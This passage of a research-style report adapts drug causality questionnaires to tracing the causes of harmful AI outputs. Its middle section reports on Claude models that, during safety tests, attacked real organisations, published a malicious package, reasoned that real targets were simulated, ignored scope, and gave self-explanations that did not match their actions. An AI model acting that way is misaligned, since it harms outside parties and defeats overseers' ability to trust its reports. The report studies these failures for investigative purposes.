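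### When nobody can withdraw pretraining

A developer can undo fine-tuning by restoring the checkpoint saved before it. No checkpoint lacks only the harmful part of pretraining, so removing that part would require repeating all of pretraining on a filtered corpus and then redoing the fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to filter out or add their documents during pretraining, but this was beyond their budget even though their largest model had only 27 billion weights.

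Developers can pretrain small models on filtered and unfiltered data at a lower cost than retraining a large model. Comparing the small models can show whether a kind of text can make models more harmful, which is WHO's "Can it?" question. The comparison can't settle the "Did it?" question for one output from a much larger model, because that model may have learned the same thing from other documents.

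Most investigations, then, have no result for withdrawing pretraining. That item should be marked "unassessable", as the Liverpool flowchart allows for drugs that a patient cannot safely stop, and should count neither for nor against pretraining. Pretraining can fairly be rated a "possible" cause if the base model produces the harm from a rewritten prompt or shows the relevant features before any fine-tuning. A "probable" rating would require a comparison with a model that had different pretraining data and the same fine-tuning. An investigator can reach a firmer verdict on fine-tuning, because restoring the clinic's old version lowers the harm rate from 40% to 5%. This establishes that the new fine-tuning raised the rate, but not how much pretraining contributed to the new version's harmful outputs or to the remaining 5%.

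## How Anthropic traced the causes of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Few investigators have the transcripts, checkpoints and training records needed to run all these tests. Anthropic had them in the summer of 2026, when it discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during safety tests. It used most of the methods described so far, and its conclusion about the causes changed within six weeks.

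### What happened

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models run without the filters that block hacking in the public products. The prompts in these exercises told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents:

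| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and downloaded and altered user records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
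| An internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system after its own target had shut down | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs, after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The main experiments cover only the first three incidents.

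### Two readings of the same transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software around the model, and alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend. On this reading, the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise because the prompt contained false information. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models, the research model, stopped attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the oldest, Opus 4.7, continued.

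A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' alignment. The assessment of 9 September went further and described two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. But it withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, because its only evidence was what they had written.

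One experiment behind the change tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said that 79% of the results probably did. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real about 1% of the time, called it part of the simulation 72% of the time, and ignored the question the remaining 27%.

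The gap, though striking, doesn't prove bias. The fresh copies were asked a direct question and were not given the prompt's false statement about internet access. An unbiased model that relied on the prompt might have produced a similar gap. Replays in the original context are a better test for bias.

Resampling also weakened the hopeful pattern. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original result was lucky. If the chance of stopping were 5.5% in every ten actions, independent of earlier decisions, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is the case.

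### Changing what the models read

The most informative tests on Mythos 5 started at its 67th action, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic edited the preceding tool output to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, for example by adding details of a genuine or fake security certificate, and let the model continue for five turns. Realistic cues made the model more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%.

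The harmful actions did not become rarer as the model's mistaken belief weakened, which is the best evidence against the July reading that this belief was the main cause. Still, a model that says a target may be real does not necessarily believe that it is. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation" and then continued.

When Anthropic added a blunter line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This fits the charge of recklessness well, because the model stopped when it was certain to do real harm but not when it was only likely to.

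Anthropic also inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the test | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The missing scope instruction was therefore a cause, in the same way as a missing record in a customer-service agent's context. In July Anthropic had thought it likely that a prompt with clear limits would have kept Claude off the internet altogether. In August Anthropic advised its partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. The advice is sensible, but the table gives a reason to doubt that it is enough. If a reminder loses more than half its effect in three turns, a line at the start of a run with almost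 1,900 actions may have little influence by the end. (An opening instruction might last longer than a message inserted in the middle of an attack.)

Opus 4.7 responded to different edits. It had already written that its target was a real company, so further evidence of this told it nothing new. After Anthropic added a registration record for a business that had existed for years, the model acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A banner on the company's own system saying that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in almost all of those runs the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator lowered the rate to 0%. An investigator who tested only evidence that the target was real would have missed that Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission.

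Anthropic wrote the opening words of the research model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model stopped in every run when Anthropic wrote that its surroundings were real, and in none when Anthropic wrote that they were simulated. A neutral opening, used as a control, raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so interrupting the model may have had a small effect by itself.

Another edit to the research model's instructions allowed it to end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In every run, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the replay started later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command. This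 supports part of the July reading, since the software around the models left the internet open and also kept at least one model working on a task it had tried to abandon.

### Changing the model

Anthropic next replayed the same transcripts with different models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it declined to take the next step in about 23% of replays. The newer Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%, and Opus 5 declined in all of them. But at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, while two much older models declined about 85% of the time. A model's behavior in one of these situations is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

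A replay starts halfway through an attack, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises that ran from the start. None could be solved within its stated scope. Another model, the auditor, simulated the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic measured the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026 and built similar exercises of its own. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. These are the results for four models that both groups tested:

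| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's exercises | Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI's exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

The columns differ partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, but Mythos 5 has the worst result in both. With Opus 5 as the baseline, the excess fraction for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's exercises is (82 − 31) / 82, or 62%. The model therefore mattered a great deal, even though every model received the same kind of task. The result also supports the doubt about scope instructions, because these exercises stated their scope and Mythos 5 still exceeded it in most runs.

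The open internet connection was also necessary for the real incidents, so its excess fraction is close to 100%. As with the clinic's prompt and fine-tune, the two figures add up to more than 100% because the harm would not have occurred without both causes. The July and September readings therefore agree about the misconfiguration but differ on whether a well-behaved model in the same position would have done the same thing. The comparison with other models suggests that it often would not have.

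Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An accidental internet connection can't explain these actions, because AISI had switched on internet access deliberately.

The simulated rates are not estimates of how the models would behave in ordinary use. In Anthropic's exercises, the models did severe harm only when their reasoning correctly described at least part of the surroundings as fake. A model may behave worse than it otherwise would if it knows that nothing is real, but better if it suspects a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so far more often. For this reason, the researchers do not attribute the newer models' lower rates to better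 alignment.

Anthropic's ranking of the models is also less certain than its wording implies. Another set of exercises tested whether models would try to escape a sealed environment during ordinary programming work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

### Searching the training for a cause

Differences between models suggest a cause in training, so Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in training. It ran each model through 12 simulated scenarios five times and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

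Older models had scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were among a group with averages between 4.5 and 5.9, yet they did severe harm in only 21% to 39% of the hacking exercises. Biased reasoning alone therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82%. Greater ability may be part of the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back from an attack, the reasons they gave were mostly practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies would get past more of these obstacles.

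Anthropic then searched the records of reinforcement learning for milder cases, in which a model noticed a rule and argued its way around it. A classifier flagged these percentages of training episodes:

| Model | Early in training | Late in training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% | −2.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | −1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% | −0.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
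| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0 |

Because the rates did not rise, Anthropic concluded that reinforcement learning was not obviously rewarding the habit. This conclusion is reasonable for the mild cases, but those cases are weak evidence about the severe ones. Late in training, Mythos 5.1 had a slightly higher rate than Mythos 5 but did much better in the test scenarios.

A rarer pattern in Mythos 5's training looks more like the incidents. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or program was simulated. Many of these tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but testing it would require retraining without those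 tasks, which Anthropic does not report doing.

The strongest evidence about training comes from Anthropic's comparison of two branches that started from the same checkpoint, midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. One branch became Mythos 5, and the other received more alignment environments, which are tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure.

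| Checkpoint | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Training lowered the score by 1.1 points on the released branch and by 2.4 on the other, so the extra tasks account for about 1.3 points. Both branches had the same pretraining and the same earlier fine-tuning, so those stages can't explain the difference. But a single pair of branches can differ partly by chance, and the score measures a model's reasoning in simulations rather than how often it does harm.

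The result matters because Anthropic had earlier chosen to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without early alignment environments. During development, it trained one version with the environments and another without them but with a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second because employees found it much more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The company made that choice under uncertainty and under pressure to please users, which is the kind of cause Leveson wants investigators to find.

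Anthropic also tried to create the misbehaviour by training a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks where a model could earn rewards by cheating. It then put the variant in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. The experiment shows that training that rewards cheating can cause this kind of attack (WHO's "Can it?" question). It doesn't establish whether such training caused Mythos 5's misbehaviour (the "Did it?" question), since Mythos 5 never attacked in this test.

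Anthropic found no single root cause. The missing alignment environments are at best a "probable" contributor to the severity of Mythos 5's behaviour, and the simulated websites are a "possible" one.

### What a model's own explanation is worth

Agents usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, between actions. Investigators can also stop a transcript, insert a question and sample the model's answer. They may be tempted to use either as evidence, and the July verdict relied on the chain of thought.

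Mythos 5's answers changed with circumstances unrelated to the facts. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged real-world effects in about 88% of answers. By the time the package was public, that share had fallen to nearly zero. It later rose to about 40% after the software replaced the long context with a summary.

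Follow-up questions changed the answers again. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to attack the company, but when Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. The concession is no more trustworthy than the original answer, because the follow-up was practically a leading question.

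Järviniemi and colleagues compared what Mythos 5 said about an attack with what it did. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it attacked a software maintainer in AISI's incident, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then asked the model about the situation and, separately, let it continue the task with simulated tools. After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But with all 16, it attacked in every sample. Only a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

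Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

Anthropic also tried to check what Mythos 5 said against its internal activations, using a tool that translates them into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false translations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

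The written reasoning is still useful. It is part of the context, so it can affect what the model does next, as the research model's replaced opening showed. It is also a good source of hypotheses. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was part of the exercise, which suggested testing a banner that denied permission, and the banner changed its actions. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but the corresponding test did not change its actions. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is odd, since its own results are a reason to trust the edited replays more.

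### Weak points and outside checks

The replays also have a weakness, because each starts from a transcript that already contains hours of misbehaviour, which the model may simply continue. In all three transcripts, the model that had produced the text was the least likely, or nearly the least likely, to hold back at the decision point. A model may be more likely than others to continue its own text. Anthropic also chose these transcripts because those models had gone ahead, which contributes to the pattern.

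Models also did most of the grading, and the rates depend on what the grader counts. At action 67, Mythos 5 was graded as acting outside the exercise in about 45% of unedited runs in one test, and as proceeding with its plan in about 77% in another. Anthropic read the flagged outputs but could not check every label, and it puts more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The main finding for Mythos 5 is such a comparison, so a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient would affect it less.

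Anthropic investigated itself and chose which tests to run and publish. Its account is more credible because its second conclusion was more critical of its model than the first, and because it admitted a mistake in its own training. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript, which outsiders can read, but they need access to the model to repeat the experiments. AISI's study of a different incident supports the main findings, although the two groups shared results as they worked and AISI had its own incident to explain.

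METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was supposed to provide a fully independent check. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement that gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December 2026.

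METR published two other reviews of Anthropic in the autumn, which differ in how much readers can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal company report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the incident review is redacted in a similar way, readers will learn METR's verdict but may be unable to judge the evidence behind it.

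## Turning the drug questionnaire into one for AI outputs

Anthropic's investigators weighed dozens of experiments without a fixed procedure. A smaller company might want something closer to the Naranjo questionnaire, with set questions and a verdict at the end. No such causality scale appears to exist for AI outputs. Most related research instead uses AI to judge reactions to drugs, and *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* describes a planned review of that work. The adaptation here is therefore a new proposal, and nobody has tested it.

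An earlier adaptation in medicine gives reason for caution. *Nutrient Drug Interaction Probability Scale (NDIPS)*, a 2024 master's thesis, adapted the Drug Interaction Probability Scale to interactions between drugs and nutrients. The new scale did not always give a high probability when applied to published reports of established interactions.

### The ten questions translated

The suspect is now a particular version of a layer, such as the clinic's new system prompt, and the harm rate replaces the patient's symptoms. The harm "improves" if the rate falls by more than chance would explain. It "reappears with a placebo" if the rate with the placebo is about as high as with the suspect.

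| Drug question | Counterpart for a layer | Effect of being able to rerun the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous reports | Have others shown that this version of the layer causes this kind of output? | None |
| 2. Timing | Did the harmful outputs begin after this layer changed? | None; logs supply the dates |
| 3. Dechallenge | Does the harm rate fall when the investigator removes the text or restores the old version? | Much stronger |
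| 4. Rechallenge | Does the rate rise again when the investigator puts the layer back? | Much stronger |
| 5. Alternative causes | Could another layer have produced the output without this one? | Stronger |
| 6. Placebo | Does the rate stay high with a neutral prompt or a harmless fine-tune instead? | Stronger for prompts, less so for training |
| 7. Toxic concentration | Do the logs prove that this layer was active? | None; the question becomes weaker |
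| 8. Dose-response | Does the rate rise with stronger wording or more of the suspect training data? | Stronger for prompts, expensive for training |
| 9. Earlier reaction in the same patient | Has this layer caused similar failures in this system before? | Little |
| 10. Objective evidence | Is there a complete log of the harmful output? | None |

Dechallenge and rechallenge become the most useful additions when the questionnaire is applied to AI outputs. A doctor gets one observation from a rechallenge and may endanger the patient, while an investigator can remove and restore a prompt hundreds of times without endangering anyone. The placebo question also becomes useful. Gallagher and colleagues dropped it from the Liverpool tool because doctors rarely give placebos outside clinical trials, but a clinic can easily use a neutral paragraph about parking as a placebo in a prompt.

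A placebo for fine-tuning is harder to find, because harmless training data can also make a model less safe. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on mathematics, sentiment labelling or code, and the models then complied with harmful requests more often. The effect also depends on which harmless examples are used. *DataShield* (2026) ranked the examples in ordinary datasets by how likely they seemed to weaken safety, and training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than before. A developer's choice of placebo could therefore change whether the same fine-tune appears to have caused a harmful output.

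The best placebo matches the suspect data in everything except the suspected feature. For insecure code, that means secure code written for the same requests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on such data seven times and found almost no misaligned answers. Another control from the original 2025 research, which kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for teaching purposes, had also looked harmless. But when Dubiński and colleagues put their test questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports the same pattern with a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class, which had no such effect on the model before fine-tuning. An investigator should therefore test a placebo model in the context of the incident as well as on standard questions.

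Dose-response is easy to test for a prompt, because the investigator can soften the suspect line or make it more forceful. For training data, a "no" to the dose-response question is weaker evidence than it seems. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some individual questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of three shares and found that chance did not explain the pattern.

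Several questions lose their meaning when applied to AI outputs. A patient may or may not have taken a drug before falling ill, but pretraining, a prompt and a decoding rule precede every output, so question 2 is informative only if it concerns version changes. Question 7 loses even more of its meaning, because a toxic level of a drug in the blood is evidence that the drug did harm, while a log entry shows only that a layer was in use. Question 10 confirms that the output occurred, not what caused it. A layer that nobody has tested therefore gets 1 point for being active and 1 for the log, and loses 1 because other causes exist, for a total of 1, which counts as "possible". Questions 7 and 10 work better as conditions for starting an assessment. Ezell and colleagues take that approach, matching possible causes with the records needed to test them and recommending that developers and deployers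 keep those records for investigators.

Questions 1 and 9 can overlap when applied to AI outputs. In medicine, question 1 covers reactions in other people, and question 9 covers earlier reactions in the same patient. One model serves everybody, so a rater could count a single earlier failure under both questions. A drug also stays the same for decades, but a developer may replace a fine-tune within months, before anyone has published a conclusive report on it.

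Sometimes the harm comes from something missing, such as a deleted line that used to send questions about medication to a nurse. Naranjo and colleagues handled the medical equivalent, a reaction to stopping a drug, by reversing the tests. For the chatbot, dechallenge would mean restoring the line, and rechallenge would mean deleting it again.

### Scoring the clinic's chatbot

The clinic's case has the harm rates 1% with both old versions, 5% with only the new prompt, 4% with only the new fine-tune and 40% with both. Suppose that a softened version of the prompt's suspect line gives a rate between 4% and 40%, and that the developer kept no partly trained versions of the new fine-tune. With the original weights, the scores are:

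| Question | New prompt | New fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous reports | Don't know: 0 | Don't know: 0 |
| 2. Timing | Yes: +2 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Dechallenge | Yes: +1 | Yes: +1 |
| 4. Rechallenge | Yes: +2 | Yes: +2 |
| 6. Placebo | No: +1 | No: +1 |
| 7. Active | Yes: +1 | Yes: +1 |
| 8. Dose-response | Yes: +1 | Don't know: 0 |
| 9. Earlier failures | Don't know: 0 | Don't know: 0 |
| 10. Objective record | Yes: +1 | Yes: +1 |
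| Total before question 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Total if question 5 is "no" (+2) | 11, definite | 10, definite |
| Total if question 5 is "yes" (−1) | 8, probable | 7, probable |

A rater could defend either answer to question 5. The new fine-tune and the new prompt each sometimes cause the harm without the other, which suggests "yes". But according to LiverTox, a factor that only makes a patient more susceptible is not an alternative cause. A model that follows a bad instruction too readily could fall under that rule, which suggests "no". The rater's answer determines whether both suspects are rated "probable" or "definite", even though the evidence is the same.

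A rater who couldn't decide might answer "don't know", although LiverTox reserves that answer for incomplete investigations. The totals would stay at 9 for the prompt, making it a "definite" cause, and 8 for the fine-tune, making it a "probable" one. Under the rule that the highest scorer is the cause, the clinic would be blamed, even though the prompt scores one point higher only because rewording a prompt is cheaper than retraining a model.

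None of these totals shows that the harm needed both changes. Comparing the clinic's case with two others shows why. In one, the effects of the prompt and the fine-tune add together. In the other, the prompt and a leaflet, both recent additions, give the same wrong advice, and either alone is enough to cause the harm.

| Case | Neither suspect | Prompt only | Other suspect only | Both | Totals with "yes" on question 5 |
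|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's two changes | 1% | 5% | 4% | 40% | 8 and 7 |
| Effects that add up | 1% | 21% | 20% | 40% | 8 and 7 |
| Prompt and leaflet | 1% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 2 and 2 |

The top two cases get identical totals, though the interaction accounts for 32 of the 39 added points in one and none in the other. In the third case, removing either text barely changes the rate, so each text scores zero on dechallenge and rechallenge and loses a point on the placebo question. Both are therefore rated only "possible", even though each produces the harm nine times out of ten.

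Naranjo and colleagues advised scoring drugs as a unit when an interaction is suspected. Scoring the prompt and the leaflet this way would capture their joint effect, because removing both lowers the rate to 1%. It would still not distinguish the other two cases, because restoring both old versions has the same effect in each.

### A revised form

To fix these problems, the new form has a row for every layer, so that any omission is noticeable. It uses measured harm rates instead of "yes" and "no", includes a separate question about interaction, and allows the verdicts "joint" and "unassessable". Answers are not scored with points. Before filling in the form, the investigator confirms that a log of the output and its context exists and writes down what counts as harmful.

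Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall rates of emergent misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also point out that published rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The form should therefore name one specific harm, such as advice to stop an anticoagulant, and use the same grader for every row.

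For each layer, the investigator chooses a replacement, measures the harm rate with it and computes the excess fraction. The clinic's form might look like this, with invented results from 1,000 runs per condition. The harm rate with nothing replaced is 40%.

| Layer | Replacement | Harm rate | Excess fraction (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None available | Not measurable | None | Possible |
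| Fine-tuning | Previous version | 5% | 87.5% (83 to 91) | Joint, both needed |
| System prompt | Previous version | 4% | 90% (86 to 93) | Joint, both needed |
| User input | Same question in other words | 38% | 5% (−6 to 15) | No effect found |
| Other context | Retrieved documents removed | 41% | −2.5% (−14 to 8) | No effect found |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.5 instead of 1 | 31% | 22.5% (13 to 31) | Contributing |
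| Serving software | Another server | Not measurable; no log of the original server | None | Unassessable |

Pretraining is "possible" because the base model also gave the harmful advice when the investigator rewrote the conversation as plain text.

The interaction question needs the harm rates for all four combinations of two suspects:

$$I = r_{\text{both}} - r_{A} - r_{B} + r_{\text{neither}}$$

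Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rates with only one suspect present. For the clinic, $I$ = 40 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 32 points, with an interval of about 28 to 36. For the prompt and the leaflet, $I$ = 92 − 90 − 90 + 1 = −87 points. A large positive value means that the harm mostly occurs when both suspects are present, and a large negative value means that either one is enough to cause it. If the two effects are additive, $I$ is 0.

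This question can already be applied to published data. Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training mixture to 90%, after which 25.0% of the model's answers were misaligned when the coding prompt was present, compared with fewer than 0.4% when it was absent. The prompt had no effect on the ordinary model. $I$ is therefore at least 24.6 percentage points, which is nearly all of the rise.

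Seven layers form 21 pairs, and testing them all would be wasteful. An investigator can start with the layers that mattered individually and then restore every replaceable layer at once. If that lowers the rate much more than any single replacement did, some pair may have an either-enough pattern that the single replacements missed, and the investigator continues testing pairs.

The verdicts follow from these measurements:

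| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main cause | The whole interval for the excess fraction is above 50%, and neither joint verdict applies |
| Joint, both needed | The interaction with another layer is positive and makes up at least half of their combined effect |
| Joint, either enough | Replacing one layer changes little, but replacing it together with another lowers the rate substantially |
| Contributing | The interval is above zero but not entirely above 50%, and neither joint verdict applies |
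| No effect found | The interval includes zero, and no joint verdict applies |
| Possible | Nobody can withdraw the layer, but indirect evidence points to it |
| Pending | Somebody could run the test but has not |
| Unassessable | The records or access needed for a test are missing, and the investigator names them |

These rules give a different result for each of the three cases that the scored questionnaire confused. The clinic's changes are "joint, both needed", the prompt and the leaflet are "joint, either enough", and the two suspects whose effects add up are each "contributing".

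### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian assessment can go further and divide the probability among complete explanations. Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues worked out how to do this for drugs in *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* (1986). When two drugs may have interacted, their list of explanations must include each drug alone and the two together.

For a single drug, they take the prior odds from the excess fraction among similar patients. They then update those odds with five likelihood ratios, one each for the patient's history, the timing, the features of the event, what happened when the drug was stopped (dechallenge) and what happened when it was restarted (rechallenge).

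An investigator of a chatbot can estimate the excess fraction for the specific conversation directly, by resampling. That fraction already includes the dechallenge results, so multiplying by a likelihood ratio for dechallenge would count the same evidence twice.

The clinic's harm rates are enough to divide up the explanations. In this example, 40 of 100 sets of random draws lead to a harmful reply with both new versions. We assume that neither change ever prevents a harm, and that no reply that depended on the changes could have come from either one alone.

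| Explanation of the reply | Harmful replies | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It would have occurred with neither change | 1 | 2.5% |
| It needed only the new prompt | 4 | 10% |
| It needed only the new fine-tune | 3 | 7.5% |
| It needed both | 32 | 80% |

The second assumption may be wrong, but the decision doesn't change if it is. At most, three of the replies could have come from either change alone, in which case 35 of the 40 (87.5%) would have needed both. Lane and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which the assessor repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values to see whether the decision changes.

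The Bayesian version is most useful when the records have gaps. Suppose the developer was moving traffic to the new fine-tune gradually, half of requests were going to it, and the log does not show which version answered the patient. With the new prompt, the new version gives harmful advice in 40% of runs and the old one in 5%, a likelihood ratio of 8. The reply the patient received also opened by praising the question, as 30% of the new version's harmful replies do and 3% of the old version's, a ratio of 10. Multiplying the even starting odds by both ratios gives odds of 80 to 1 that the new version answered. The probability that the reply needed both changes then falls only from 80% to 79%. On the revised form, the missing log entry would have made fine-tuning "unassessable" despite this evidence.

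The two approaches have been compared in practice only for drugs. Lanctot and Naranjo (1995), in *Comparison of the Bayesian-Approach and a Simple Algorithm*, applied a Bayesian instrument and the Naranjo scale to 106 difficult cases, which gave 130 ratings because some patients took several drugs. With the Bayesian instrument, 83 ratings had a probability of 75% or more and 30 had a probability of 25% or less. On the Naranjo scale, 128 of the 130 scored between 1 and 8.9 points, so almost none were "definite" or "doubtful". The rank correlation between the two was 0.45. Lanctot and Naranjo suggest using the scale for screening and the Bayesian instrument for serious cases. That seems sensible, but nobody knew the true causes, so the Bayesian instrument's high and low probabilities may be wrong.

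For AI outputs, the revised form is the better default because it requires fewer assumptions and an outsider can check each row. The Bayesian calculation is worth adding when the case is serious and an important record is missing.

### Objections to the form

Naranjo's weights were never justified even for drugs, and they are more arbitrary still for language models. Lane and colleagues argue that no method should limit in advance how much any one finding can count. The Naranjo scale does, since a rechallenge is worth 2 points whether it consists of one run or a thousand. Dropping the points removes this problem, but some choices remain arbitrary. The 50% line in the revised form has some basis in the legal standard of "more likely than not", while the rule that an interaction must make up half of the combined effect is only a convention. Measuring interaction by addition is also a choice.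 If harm rates multiplied instead, the expected rate from the clinic's two changes would be 1% × 5 × 4 = 20%. The observed 40% exceeds that too, but a milder case could count as an interaction on one scale and not on the other.

Readers may also trust the decimals too much. An interval of 86% to 93% accounts only for sampling error in 1,000 runs, not for a biased grader, a provider that has changed the model since the incident, or the choice of replacement. Changing the replacement alone moved the excess fraction for the clinic's prompt between 60% and 99%, so the replacement has its own column.

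We don't know whether two investigators would fill in the form the same way. Raters of drug cases disagreed most about alternative causes, and Gallagher and colleagues complained that the wording of Naranjo's question 5, which asks about them, makes it hard to answer "no". The revised form turns that question into measurements, but investigators must still judge which replacements to use, which pairs to test and what counts as harm. Early drafts of such tools also tend to be bad. In the first trial of the Liverpool flowchart, 85% of the ratings were "definite", because raters could reach that verdict without a rechallenge or an earlier reaction.

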